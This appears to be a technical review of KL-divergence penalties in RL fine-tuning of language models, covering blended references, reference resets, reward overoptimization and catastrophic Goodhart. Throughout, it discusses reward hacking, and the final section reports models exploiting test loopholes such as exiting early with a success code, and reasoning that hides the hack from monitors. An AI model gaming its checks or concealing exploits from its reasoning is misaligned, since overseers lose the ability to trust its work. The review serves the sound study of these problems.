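The multiplier is 0.74 when half of the responses succeed and 0.29 when only one of eight does. With this change, the MathVista score rose to 66.1%, above the 64.1% scored without any penalty.

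The rule treats a rare success on a hard question as a discovery worth learning from, and it would treat an exploit that the checker accepts the same way. In *Kevin*, exploits were most likely to be the only rewarded responses when the task was too hard for the model. In that situation, the rule would weaken the penalty on the exploit by about 70%, while GRPO gave it an unusually large advantage.

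## The case for a moving or blended reference, and whether small steps limit total change

Some researchers keep the KL penalty but change the reference model. He et al. use a blend of the base and current policies as the reference, while others periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained. Both methods let the policy keep improving while each step stays small. Small steps can still add up to a large total change, and we can calculate how large with a few lines of algebra.

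### Joining the two penalties

He et al. argue that the update limit and the base-policy penalty come to conflict as training proceeds. The policy must stay within the regions both permit, and the overlap between those regions shrinks as the sampling policy moves away from the base policy. High-reward behavior may then be out of reach, even if the policy could have learned it through stable updates.

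Of the two limits, only the base-policy penalty permanently excludes policies. Suppose it acts as a hard limit of K nats from the base policy. KL(π‖π₀) is convex in π, so any mixture of two policies within the limit is also within it. The policy can therefore move from one to the other through a series of mixtures, each close to the last. The update limit slows this move but doesn't rule out any policy within K nats. The base-policy penalty is supposed to guard against a flawed reward by excluding distant policies. Any method that makes those policies reachable has to relax that penalty.

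He and colleagues put both KL terms into one objective:

```
maximize   average of A(y)  −  β · [ α · KL(π ‖ π₀)  +  (1 − α) · KL(π ‖ π_t) ]
```

Here π_t is the policy at the start of round t, which is also the sampling policy for that round. β sets the combined strength of the two penalties, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the base policy's share. At α = 1, only the usual base-policy penalty remains.

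The two penalties are equivalent to a single penalty toward a blended reference, because

```
α · log(π/π₀)  +  (1 − α) · log(π/π_t)  =  log π  −  log( π₀^α · π_t^(1−α) )
```

The new reference is π₀^α · π_t^(1−α), rescaled so that its probabilities sum to 1. In the earlier example, where training raised the rate of flattery from 1% to 50%, the blended reference has a flattery rate of 9% at α = 0.5 and 39% at α = 0.1. A small α therefore leaves the reference close to the current policy.

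In their first experiment, He and colleagues added both penalties to PPO and trained models on Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. They used the large language model Qwen2-72B-Instruct to judge the responses to 1,000 test prompts.

| Method | Mean reward | Win rate over the initial model | Win rate over PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.07 | 80.9% | – |
| PPO with both penalties, no clipping | 9.52 | 88.4% | 58.5% |
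| PPO with both penalties and clipping | 9.58 | 90.4% | 60.4% |

In the paper's main experiments, the same judge also supplied the training rewards. If it did so here, a policy that had learned to exploit the judge's preferences would also win these comparisons.

The main experiments, which tested Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR), are more convincing because they used a separate judge, GPT-4-Turbo. DAR replaces the reinforcement learning update with weighted supervised fine-tuning. It samples several responses from the current policy, then trains the policy to reproduce each one with weight (π₀/π_t)^α · exp(A/β). Across summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness, DAR beat the initial model 92.4% of the time on average, compared with 85.2% for GRPO and 78.8% for PPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, DAR also had the highest length-adjusted win rate, and its responses were slightly shorter than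 the initial model's.

He et al. also report that DAR earns more reward than other methods for the same amount of KL divergence. But they measure DAR's divergence with the blended formula and the other methods' divergence from the base policy. At α = 0.1, a policy that is 20 nats from the base policy and almost identical to π_t would have a blended divergence of only about 2 nats, so this comparison doesn't show that DAR earns more reward for the same total drift.

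### What happens when the blend moves

He and colleagues prove that the best policy for one round is proportional to π₀^α · π_t^(1−α) · exp(A/β). The following derivation applies their result repeatedly and does not come from the paper. Taking logarithms and subtracting log π₀ gives

```
log( π_{t+1}/π₀ )  =  (1 − α) · log( π_t/π₀ )  +  A/β  +  constant
```

The average subtracted in the advantage is the same for every response to a prompt, so it disappears into the constant. Each round keeps a fraction 1 − α of the previous departure from the base policy and adds a new contribution of A/β. Starting from the base policy, n rounds give

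```
log( π_n/π₀ )  =  ( 1 − (1 − α)^n ) · A/(αβ)  +  constant
```

As n grows, the policy converges to π₀ · exp(A/(αβ)), rescaled. This is the best policy under an ordinary base-policy penalty with coefficient αβ, which is smaller than β. With α = 0.1, the policy covers 65% of the distance to this limit after 10 rounds and 90% after 22, measured in log probability ratios.

The earlier example with an ordinary, a good and an exploiting response shows the effect at β = 1:

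| α | Effective coefficient αβ | Exploiting response after one round | Exploiting response in the long run | Average true value in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.7% | 19.8% | −0.63 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.7% | 96.3% | −4.78 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.7% | 100% | −5 |

The first round gives the same result for every α because π_t is still the base policy. A developer who checked the model only after this round would see an improvement whatever α they had chosen.

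The blended objective can still protect against a flawed reward if developers choose αβ with that purpose in mind. With α = 0.1, they would set β to 0.5 to get the same long-run protection as an ordinary penalty of 0.05. Each update would then change the policy less, but the final policy would be the same. In one set of tests, He and colleagues used α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, for an effective coefficient of 0.005.

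They also varied α with β fixed at 0.05. As α fell, measured performance and response length both increased. At α = 0, where the base policy has no influence, they observed reward hacking. The responses were unnecessarily long, and 8% lacked the marker that ends a response. This fits the derivation, which does not limit how far the policy can move from the base policy at α = 0. The penalty toward the current policy was at full strength in that run and did not prevent the hacking.

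DAR may not converge to the policy in the formula, for two reasons. First, it divides advantages by their standard deviation. If rewards become more uniform during training, the same difference in reward produces a larger advantage, which lowers the effective coefficient further. Second, it caps each response's weight at 20. At β = 0.05, a response one standard deviation above average has an advantage weight of exp(20), or about 485 million, before the cap. At α = 0.1, the base policy would reduce that response's final weight only if the response's log-probability were at least 170 nats higher under the current policy than under the base policy.

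### Why developers reset the reference

A reference reset moves the reference all the way to the current policy, but less often. NVIDIA used resets in *Scaling Up RL* (2025) to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following. It kept a KL penalty with β = 0.0001 because the penalty made training more stable and kept the model's outputs varied. As training went on, however, the penalty could dominate the loss and limit further learning.

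When validation scores fell or stopped improving, NVIDIA copied a recent version of the policy into the reference and cleared the optimizer's stored state. The first reset followed a period of instability, and scores then started rising again. Over the whole run, average accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 13.9 in programming. It's unclear how much of the gain came from moving the reference, because each reset also cleared the optimizer's state and some coincided with changes to the data, the reward or the number of responses per prompt.

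The formula NVIDIA used to estimate the divergence may explain how such a small penalty could dominate the loss, because it contains the ratio π_ref/π. Suppose training lowers a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.00001 and the model happens to sample it anyway. The estimate for that token is then about 50,000 nats, which adds 5 to the loss even at β = 0.0001. A reset removes such spikes by making the two models equal again.

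Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, moved the reference for a different reason. They wanted shorter reasoning, so they multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a discount factor γ for every reasoning token. If γ were 0.999, for example, a correct answer would earn 0.78 after 250 reasoning tokens and 0.61 after 500. A policy that changes too quickly under this reward can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. To prevent this, they added a KL penalty toward a reference and replaced that reference with the current policy at regular intervals. They compare this penalty to a trust region.

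On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the method cut the average response from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy stayed at 91.1%. Ayoub and colleagues chose β and the time between resets to maximize accuracy when training without the discount. Their penalty is an update limit that covers several batches, and they don't present it as protection against a flawed reward. When they discounted the whole response instead of only the reasoning, the model sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers. They avoided this by changing the reward.

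*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for resets. Reinforcement learning can make the best response rarer even while the average reward rises. In REINFORCE, the basic algorithm, each update changes a response's logit (the score that determines its probability) in proportion to its current probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward.

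Suppose a poor answer has a probability of 13% and a reward of 0, a decent answer has 70% and 0.9, and the best answer has 17% and 1. The average reward is 0.80. The decent answer's logit rises in proportion to 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07, and the best answer's in proportion to 0.17 × 0.20 = 0.034. A small update therefore raises the average reward but makes the best answer slightly less probable.

Huang and colleagues prove that this effect can be extreme. In their example, the base policy gives the best response at least one time in six, yet REINFORCE makes that response exponentially rare before recovering. A base-policy penalty weak enough to allow a nearly perfect reward doesn't pull the policy back until the damage is severe. With resets, the penalty can be strong in every round while the reward still approaches its maximum. They prove that resets avoid the exponential delay for a simplified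 class of models with fixed features.

In this theory, the best response is the one with the highest reward. When training follows the theory closely enough, every policy during training gives a highest-reward response at least half as often as the base policy does, for most prompts. If that response is an exploit, the same guarantee applies to it, so it remains available for training to reinforce.

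### How small steps add up

If each round reaches its best policy before the next reset, n rounds give a policy proportional to

```
π₀ · exp( n · r/β )
```

Huang and colleagues derive this result. It is also the best policy under a fixed base-policy penalty of β/n, so ten rounds at β = 1 have the same ideal endpoint as one round at β = 0.1. Applying the formula to the example with three responses, still at β = 1, gives:

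| Rounds completed | Exploiting response | Average proxy reward | Average true value | KL from the previous policy (nats) | KL from the base policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 19.8% | 0.95 | −0.63 | 0.42 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 73.7% | 2.39 | −3.51 | 0.71 | 4.78 |
| 4 | 96.3% | 2.92 | −4.78 | 0.19 | 6.55 |

Each round moves the policy by at most 0.71 nats, but after four rounds the policy is 6.55 nats from the base policy and nearly always gives the exploiting response. The fourth round moves it only 0.19 nats, so a developer who tracked only the distance from the latest reference might conclude that training was stabilizing safely. If the developer had also measured true quality at each reset, they could have stopped after the first round.

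The divergences in the fifth column add up to only 1.41 nats. The formula also explains the difference. If R_k is the average proxy reward after round k, then

```
total drift  =  sum of the per-round KL divergences  +  (1/β) · Σ ( R_n − R_k )
```

where the last sum runs over all n rounds. If the proxy reward rises in every round, each difference in the last sum is zero or positive, so the total drift is at least the sum of the individual divergences. In the example, the second term contributes 5.14 nats.

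Clipping doesn't stop this accumulation either, even if every update stays within the band, because the band moves with the sampling policy. If each batch raises a response's probability by a factor of 1.2, the upper edge of the band at ε = 0.2, then 25 batches raise it by a factor of 1.2²⁵, or about 95. A response that began at 1% would end at 95%. If the other responses keep their relative proportions, KL(π_old‖π) is at most 0.16 nats per batch, but the total drift is 4.2 nats.

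Total drift can grow faster than the number of steps because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance when two policies are close. If n equal steps point in the same direction, the total distance is n times that of a single step, and the KL divergence is about n² times as large. If the steps point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the divergence grows roughly in proportion to n.

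For example, suppose a policy starts out equally likely to give either of two answers, and each update raises the log odds of the first by 0.1. One step produces a divergence of about 0.00125 nats. Ten steps produce 0.111 nats, about 89 times as much. The factor is slightly below 100 because the quadratic approximation becomes less accurate as the policy moves. A reward that consistently favors the same behavior produces steps in the same direction. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured roughly quadratic growth in divergence in RLHF runs without a KL penalty.

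The growth eventually stops. As n increases under the reset formula, the policy comes to give only responses with the highest possible reward, in the same proportions as the base policy. If the base policy gives such a response with probability p, the total drift approaches ln(1/p), which in the example is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. This ceiling does not protect against an exploit that earns the highest reward, because the policy reaches the ceiling only when it gives nothing but highest-reward responses.

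### How resets can still improve the true reward

These formulas suggest that resetting the reference is just a gradual way to lower β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives the same equivalence, but in its experiments resets sometimes produced a much better model.

They trained policies to summarize Reddit posts. A large reward model, which they call the gold model, stood in for human judgment and labeled the training data for a smaller reward model. They trained the policies against the smaller model, then used the gold model to compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries. The table gives the policies' win rates.

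| Starting model | GRPO with a fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, they also plotted the gold score against the divergence from the initial model, and resets did better than every fixed β they tried. In another comparison, one run used resets with β = 0.3 and the other used a fixed reference with β = 0.06, so their ideal policies should match after five rounds. Around that point, the smaller reward model scored the two runs similarly, but the gold score was much higher with resets. Keeping the original reference and dividing β by the number of the current round also helped, but less than resets did.

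The equivalence describes policies that have reached the optimum in every round, so these results don't contradict it. If both runs had reached the optimum each time, they would have produced the same policy and the same gold score, so at least one must not have. Policies that haven't reached the optimum can have the same proxy reward but very different true values. In the three-response example, two different policies have an average proxy reward of 1. One always gives the good response, and its true value is 1. The other gives the exploiting response one third of the time and the ordinary response otherwise, and its true value is about −1.67.

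Ackermann and colleagues propose that resets lead training toward flat regions, where small changes to the model's parameters barely affect the reward. They argue that exploits often occur at sharp peaks in the reward, where a slight change in the response causes a large change in its score. After each reset, the gradient grew, then shrank once the reward leveled off. As it shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses. The penalty after the next reset then kept the policy near this more reliable region, which a weaker penalty toward the original model would not do.

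The evidence for this mechanism is suggestive. The measurements fit it, but the proof assumes continuous actions with a Gaussian distribution, whereas a language model's actions are discrete tokens. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a reward can be wrong in flat regions, which their method might favor. In the three-response example, the order of the rounds would not help a policy that reached the optimum each time.

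Resets were less successful on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. A 0.5-billion-parameter model won 17.4% of comparisons with resets and 16.9% with a fixed reference. The fixed reference did better with the 1.5-billion-parameter model (27.6% against 27.1%) and the 3-billion-parameter model (52.8% against 49.2%).

The strength of the penalty may matter too. For the Pythia models, Ackermann and colleagues tried β between 0.2 and 0.4 with resets and between 0.03 and 0.10 without them. A run of 1,500 steps with β = 0.3 and a reset every 200 steps has an effective coefficient of about 0.04 by the end, which is within the range they used without resets. These runs therefore still limited total drift substantially. The *Scaling Up RL* run began with β = 0.0001, so its resets relaxed a penalty that was already very weak.

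Ackermann and colleagues also tested gradient regularization, which discourages large gradients directly and uses no reference model. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, with a same-sized language model acting as the judge. The trained model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a safeguard, but rose to 55.5% with a fixed base-policy penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization. A smaller model trained in the same setting without a safeguard learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Both methods reduced the damage from a flawed reward, and gradient regularization was more effective even though it did not measure distance from the base policy.

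### How far a policy moves without a penalty

There is also evidence that reinforcement learning keeps total drift fairly small by itself. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on examples from an outside source. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up objects. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty.

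When models performed equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had moved less from the base policy and kept more of their earlier abilities. The divergence from the base policy, measured on the new task, also predicted how much a model forgot. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language-model experiments.

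Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the smaller drift to on-policy training, in which the model learns from its own current responses. They tested this on the science questions with four methods, two that trained on the model's own responses and two that trained on fixed data. In each pair, only one method also trained on wrong answers. At the same accuracy, both on-policy methods moved the model less from the base policy than the fixed-data methods did, including the one that did not train on wrong answers.

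They also prove, in an idealized setting with rewards of 0 or 1, that on-policy training converges to the policy with the smallest KL(π‖π₀) among all the perfect-scoring policies the model can represent. If the model can represent any distribution, this is the base policy restricted to responses with a reward of 1. Its divergence from the base policy is ln(1/p), the same ceiling as for repeated resets, where p is the base policy's probability of success. That is 1.6 nats for a question the base policy answers correctly 20% of the time and 6.9 nats for one it answers correctly 0.1% of the time.

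Ordinary gradient updates may not end at exactly this policy. Under the REINFORCE rule above, if two successful responses have probabilities of 20% and 10%, the first one's logit rises twice as fast, so their relative odds change. The proof also assumes that the set of policies is convex, which may not hold for neural networks.

Lambert gives an example of limited drift. In the OLMo run with β = 0, the divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated over about a million responses while the verifiable reward improved, a pattern Lambert describes as healthy. But many agent systems train on responses from older versions of the policy. Shenfeld and colleagues did not study reinforcement learning with such data, so their result may not apply there.

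Staying close to the base policy also doesn't guarantee that a model solves the task as intended. In the earlier example of a harder question, the base policy gave wrong answers that the checker accepted ten times as often as correct ones. The closest policy with a perfect score is 4.5 nats away and keeps that ratio, so most of its answers are wrong. A policy that always answers correctly is 6.9 nats away, so a preference for small drift favors the policy that exploits the checker.

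## Whether staying near the base policy prevents reward exploitation

A policy can stay close to the base policy and still exploit its reward, as in the example of the harder question. Some researchers argue that the base-policy penalty is a weak safeguard even when developers keep the reference fixed, choose β carefully and compute the gradient correctly. It matters whether they mean that the penalty fails to prevent exploitation or that it has no effect on exploitation. There is good evidence that the penalty often fails to prevent exploitation, but several experiments found that it had an effect, sometimes a large one.

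### Measuring the damage with a known true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, as Ackermann and colleagues later did. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized GPT-3 policies, most with 1.2 billion parameters, against the proxies and recorded their proxy and gold scores. Most runs used PPO without a penalty for diverging from the base policy.

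They also tried best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response chosen from 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The response chosen from 100 described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

Individual prompts gave erratic results, but the averages followed a clear pattern. As the policy moved away from the base policy, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of KL(π‖π₀), the gold scores fit these curves:

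```
best-of-n sampling         gold score  =  d · ( a − b · d )
reinforcement learning     gold score  =  d · ( a − b · log d )
```

The constant a describes the initial improvement, and b describes the damage from overoptimization. The paper writes b as β, which is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. In the reinforcement learning runs, a was about the same for every proxy, while b was smaller for larger proxies.

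The curves also show how much room for error a developer has. With reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and falls back to the base policy's score at log d = a/b. The whole gain therefore disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the peak KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, and it successfully predicted results for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats.

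The square root makes sense because, without a penalty, divergence grew roughly quadratically with the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its highest gold score at almost the same divergence as the smaller policy. This suggests that developers could find a safe KL budget on a small model and use it for a larger one. But the budget would not carry over to another training method, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues warn that some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting either reward, while a well-targeted change could alter its behavior substantially within a small budget.

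### A penalty that acts like early stopping

In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues added base-policy penalties of several strengths. Stronger penalties made the policy settle closer to the base policy. But a policy that the penalty held at a given divergence had about the same gold score as an unpenalized policy that passed through that divergence during training. The researchers describe the penalty's effect on the gold score as "akin to early stopping".

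The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but brought no measurable gain in gold reward, so the gap between the two was larger. The higher proxy score fits the theory, because the best policy under the penalty has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same divergence.

Early stopping can still prevent a lot of damage. If the penalty holds the policy near the peak of the gold curve, the model keeps nearly all of its improvement, whereas an unpenalized run would go past the peak and lose it. But finding the peak requires a measure of true quality. A developer who has one can also save the model at its best point and skip the penalty, as Qi and colleagues did when they detected reward hacking with AlpacaEval.

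PPO's objective limits each update by implicitly penalizing KL(π_old‖π), which indirectly slows the growth of KL(π‖π₀). Gao and colleagues write that they "do not know why" this indirect effect appeared to cause less overoptimization than an explicit base-policy penalty. If the observation is right, the update limit, which is meant for stability, reduced overoptimization more than the penalty meant for safety. But they did not report an experiment that varied the update limit, so the remark is weak evidence. An update limit also only slows the policy's drift from the base policy, without setting a point where the drift stops.

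The researchers mostly used default PPO settings and warn that their result for the penalty "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters". Later work confirmed the general pattern but did not confirm that divergence alone determines the gold score. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found similar overoptimization in DPO and related methods, according to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. However, Ackermann and colleagues found that reference resets gave a 1-billion-parameter model a higher gold score at the same divergence than any fixed β they tried.

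### Equal distance, unequal quality

A reward model is most reliable on responses that resemble its training data. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, point out that a limit on divergence from the base policy doesn't select exactly these responses. The limit may rule out good responses that the reward model could judge accurately and allow others that it can't.

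To test this, they called a response unsupported if it contained a token that the reward model's training data gave no reason to expect at that point. They compared responses from training runs with the initial model's responses to the same prompts. The proxy agreed with the gold model about which was better in 75.91% of comparisons involving supported responses, but only 58.10% of those involving unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on.

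Dai and colleagues' method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), assigns the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens and leaves other tokens' values unchanged. The policy can then move far from the base policy, as long as it stays within the range of the reward model's data. Dai and colleagues compared BSPO with KL penalties of several strengths, using an 8-billion-parameter gold model. BSPO avoided overoptimization at larger divergences, while the gold score of the penalized runs rose consistently only near the base policy.

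This advantage did not appear in a later benchmark from *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, which used a smaller policy and different reward models. BSPO's gold score peaked at 0.96, below GRPO's 1.27 and PPO's 1.20, although neither of those used a KL penalty. The benchmark still supports the point that divergence is a poor guide to quality. Three of the methods reached their best gold scores at almost the same divergence:

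| Method | KL from the base policy (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of several reward models | 33.3 | 2.55 | 0.94 |
| Robust optimization of value (DRO) | 33.3 | 2.55 | 0.79 |
| Robust optimization of regret (DRRO) | 32.5 | 2.53 | 1.43 |

The rewards are improvements over the base policy, averaged over five runs. DRO assumes that the proxy is wrong in whatever way would hurt the policy most. DRRO also allows for errors in the proxy, but it minimizes regret, the gap between the policy and the best policy for the corrected reward. DRRO is the paper's own method and was tuned using the stronger reward model, which may explain part of its lead. Even so, the gold reward varied by 81% among policies with nearly the same divergence and proxy reward.

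*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* calls KL regularization "a last-resort hedge". The researchers prefer to correct the reward because the penalty doesn't fix the proxy reward's errors. The criticism is fair when developers know enough to make a useful correction, but a hedge is most useful when they don't know where the reward is wrong.

DRRO itself needs an estimate of how large the proxy's errors might be. Its developers increase this estimate as the policy moves away from the base policy, so they dropped the penalty but kept the divergence as a warning sign. They justify this with a standard inequality, which holds for any positive λ:

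```
average error under π   ≤   (1/λ) · [ KL(π‖π₀)  +  log( average of exp(λ · error) under π₀ ) ]
```

Here the error is the absolute difference between the proxy and true rewards. In the earlier example with three responses, the exploiting response has an error of 8, because its proxy reward is 3 and its true reward is −5. At β = 1, the best choice of λ limits the average error to about 0.3, and the actual average is 0.14. A small divergence can therefore limit the damage from a flawed reward, but only if the last term is finite, which depends on how often the base policy produces responses with extreme errors.

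### Extreme rewards at almost no KL cost

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the case in which the last term is infinite. They treat the proxy reward as the true value plus an error and examine the distribution of that error over the base policy's responses. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are a common example. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

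If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, they prove, some policy has an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the base policy as small as one likes. To construct it, choose a very high threshold t and take all the responses with a reward above t. Raise their total probability to c/t, for some constant c, and reduce the probability of all other responses slightly. A fraction c/t of responses now earns more than t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. The KL cost is roughly

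```
(c/t) · log( new probability / old probability )
```

As t increases, c/t shrinks faster than the logarithm grows, so the cost approaches zero.

For example, suppose that under the base policy, the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³ for any t of at least 1, so the average reward is 1.5. The table shows what happens when a policy raises that probability to 1/t^0.8, a variation that Kwa and colleagues use to make the average grow without limit.

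| Threshold t | Base probability of exceeding it | New probability | Average proxy reward | KL from the base policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.4% | 7.5 | 0.057 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0016% | 25 | 0.00047 |
| 1 billion | 10⁻²⁷ | 0.0000063% | 96 | 0.0000028 |

The reward rises and the divergence falls from each row to the next. But if the true value of every response is between 0 and 1, the average true value in the first row can differ from the base policy's by at most 0.004, and by even less in the other rows. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this result, in which the policy earns an enormous proxy reward but is no more useful than the base policy. A developer who looked only at the reward and the divergence would think training had gone extremely well.

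No choice of β prevents reward exploitation when the reward is heavy-tailed. The formula for the best penalized policy divides by Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the base policy. With a heavy-tailed reward, Z is infinite for every β, so there is no best policy.

The theorem doesn't contradict the earlier guarantee for small KL budgets, because the exploiting responses remain rare. "Catastrophic" here means that training brings no benefit, and the policy does serious harm only if those rare responses are extremely bad. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training would increase both the reward and the divergence, which might also raise the true value. Training can reinforce only responses that the model produces. A run that sampled 10 million responses would have about a 1% chance of producing one with a base probability of one in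 a billion, unless training on other responses had already made it more common.

### Caps, light tails and dependent errors

Developers can rule out catastrophic Goodhart by capping the reward for each response. If no response in the example could earn more than 10, reaching an average of 7.5 in the same way would mean drawing 71% of responses from the base policy's top 0.1%. The KL divergence would be about 4.3 nats, 76 times the value in the first row of the table. A verifiable reward of 0 or 1 is already capped.

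Limiting the average reward doesn't help. Suppose the training objective applies a function that levels off at high values to the policy's average reward. A policy can reach the flat part with a few enormous rewards, after which it can improve the objective only by reducing its divergence from the base policy. Kwa and colleagues conclude that nearly all the best policies for this objective are about as useful as the base policy.

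Capping individual rewards has a drawback when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward has upper and lower limits, so it has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. A cap also doesn't make the reward accurate, as the example with three responses showed.

With a light-tailed reward, a policy can't raise its average reward much without moving away from the base policy. Kwa and colleagues prove the stronger result that the best policy's true value grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that the true value and the error are independent and light-tailed and the true value has no upper limit.

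Normal distributions make this easy to see. Suppose the true value and the error are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The best policy under the penalty shifts both means by 1/β:

| β | KL from the base policy (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 8 | 4 |

Half of the proxy reward is always error in this case, yet weakening the KL penalty always improves the policy, so the penalty provides no useful protection. When errors are heavy-tailed, the penalty can't guarantee any improvement. The safety argument for it therefore depends on cases where errors are light-tailed but related to true quality, so that optimizing the proxy too far selects worse responses.

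Current reward models seem to be in this middle range. Gao and colleagues derived a similar result for independent, normally distributed errors, but noted that this result can't explain why their gold score fell. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout that data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Kwa and colleagues also show that a proxy can be right on average and still mislead. If it is exact for very good and very bad responses but noisy for middling ones, the highest scores go to middling responses with large errors in their favor.

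Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores for the Llama texts were close to normally distributed. It was unclear whether the larger model's scores for random tokens were heavy-tailed, but random tokens are a much less realistic base policy than a chat model.

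Ordinary sampling rarely finds extreme values, so they also searched for token sequences that maximized the larger reward model's score. The best one scored only about 2.6 points above the Llama model's average and was very improbable under that model, with a log probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model and gain only 0.026 points of reward. With a heavy-tailed reward, the same divergence could have produced a far larger gain.

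The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but doesn't prove, that its error is light-tailed too. But if these models are typical, catastrophic Goodhart is more of a concern for future rewards, such as an agent's profits, than for ordinary chatbot training. Kwa and colleagues also conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

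### Reward hacking with the penalty switched on

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested the KL penalty in an environment with known exploits. They trained four open models, with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, on programming problems and left three loopholes in the tests, one of which let a program exit early with a code that signals success. In the main experiment, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. Passing the tests earned 4 points, and presenting the reasoning in the right format earned 1.

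The researchers set β to 0, 0.005 or 0.02, and every model learned to hack at most of these values. In one run, the 32-billion-parameter model learned to hack and later stopped. In further runs with that model, which also included β = 0.1, it learned to hack faster at lower values. The penalty therefore seems to have slowed hacking in these runs without reliably preventing it.

The size of the penalty helps explain this. As calculated earlier, always using an exploit that the base policy uses 1% of the time gives a KL divergence of about 4.6 nats, which is a penalty of only 0.09 points at β = 0.02. Even at a base rate of one in a billion, the penalty would be only 0.41 points, compared with a reward of 4 points for passing. By the formula for the best policy, keeping a one-in-a-million exploit below 1% would require a β of at least 0.43, more than 20 times the largest value in the main experiment.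 These figures are rough because the training algorithm also rescales rewards within each group of responses. The study is good evidence that small penalties don't stop a high-reward exploit, especially one that the prompt describes, but it provides little evidence about strong penalties.

Golechha and colleagues also checked whether the models' written reasoning matched what they did. When the 7-billion-parameter model was trained with β = 0.02, its reasoning was unfaithful much more often than with β = 0, although it hacked at a similar rate. The 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Typically, the model worked toward a proper solution in its reasoning, then submitted a hack anyway. The researchers don't claim that the penalty caused this, because they made only these two comparisons and didn't repeat them with more random seeds.

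A plausible explanation is that mentioning a loophole in the reasoning would add to the KL penalty without raising the reward, which depends on the submitted program. The hack with the smallest penalty keeps the base policy's usual reasoning and changes only a few tokens of code. If this is what happened, a penalty too weak to prevent hacking could still make the hacking harder to detect from the reasoning.

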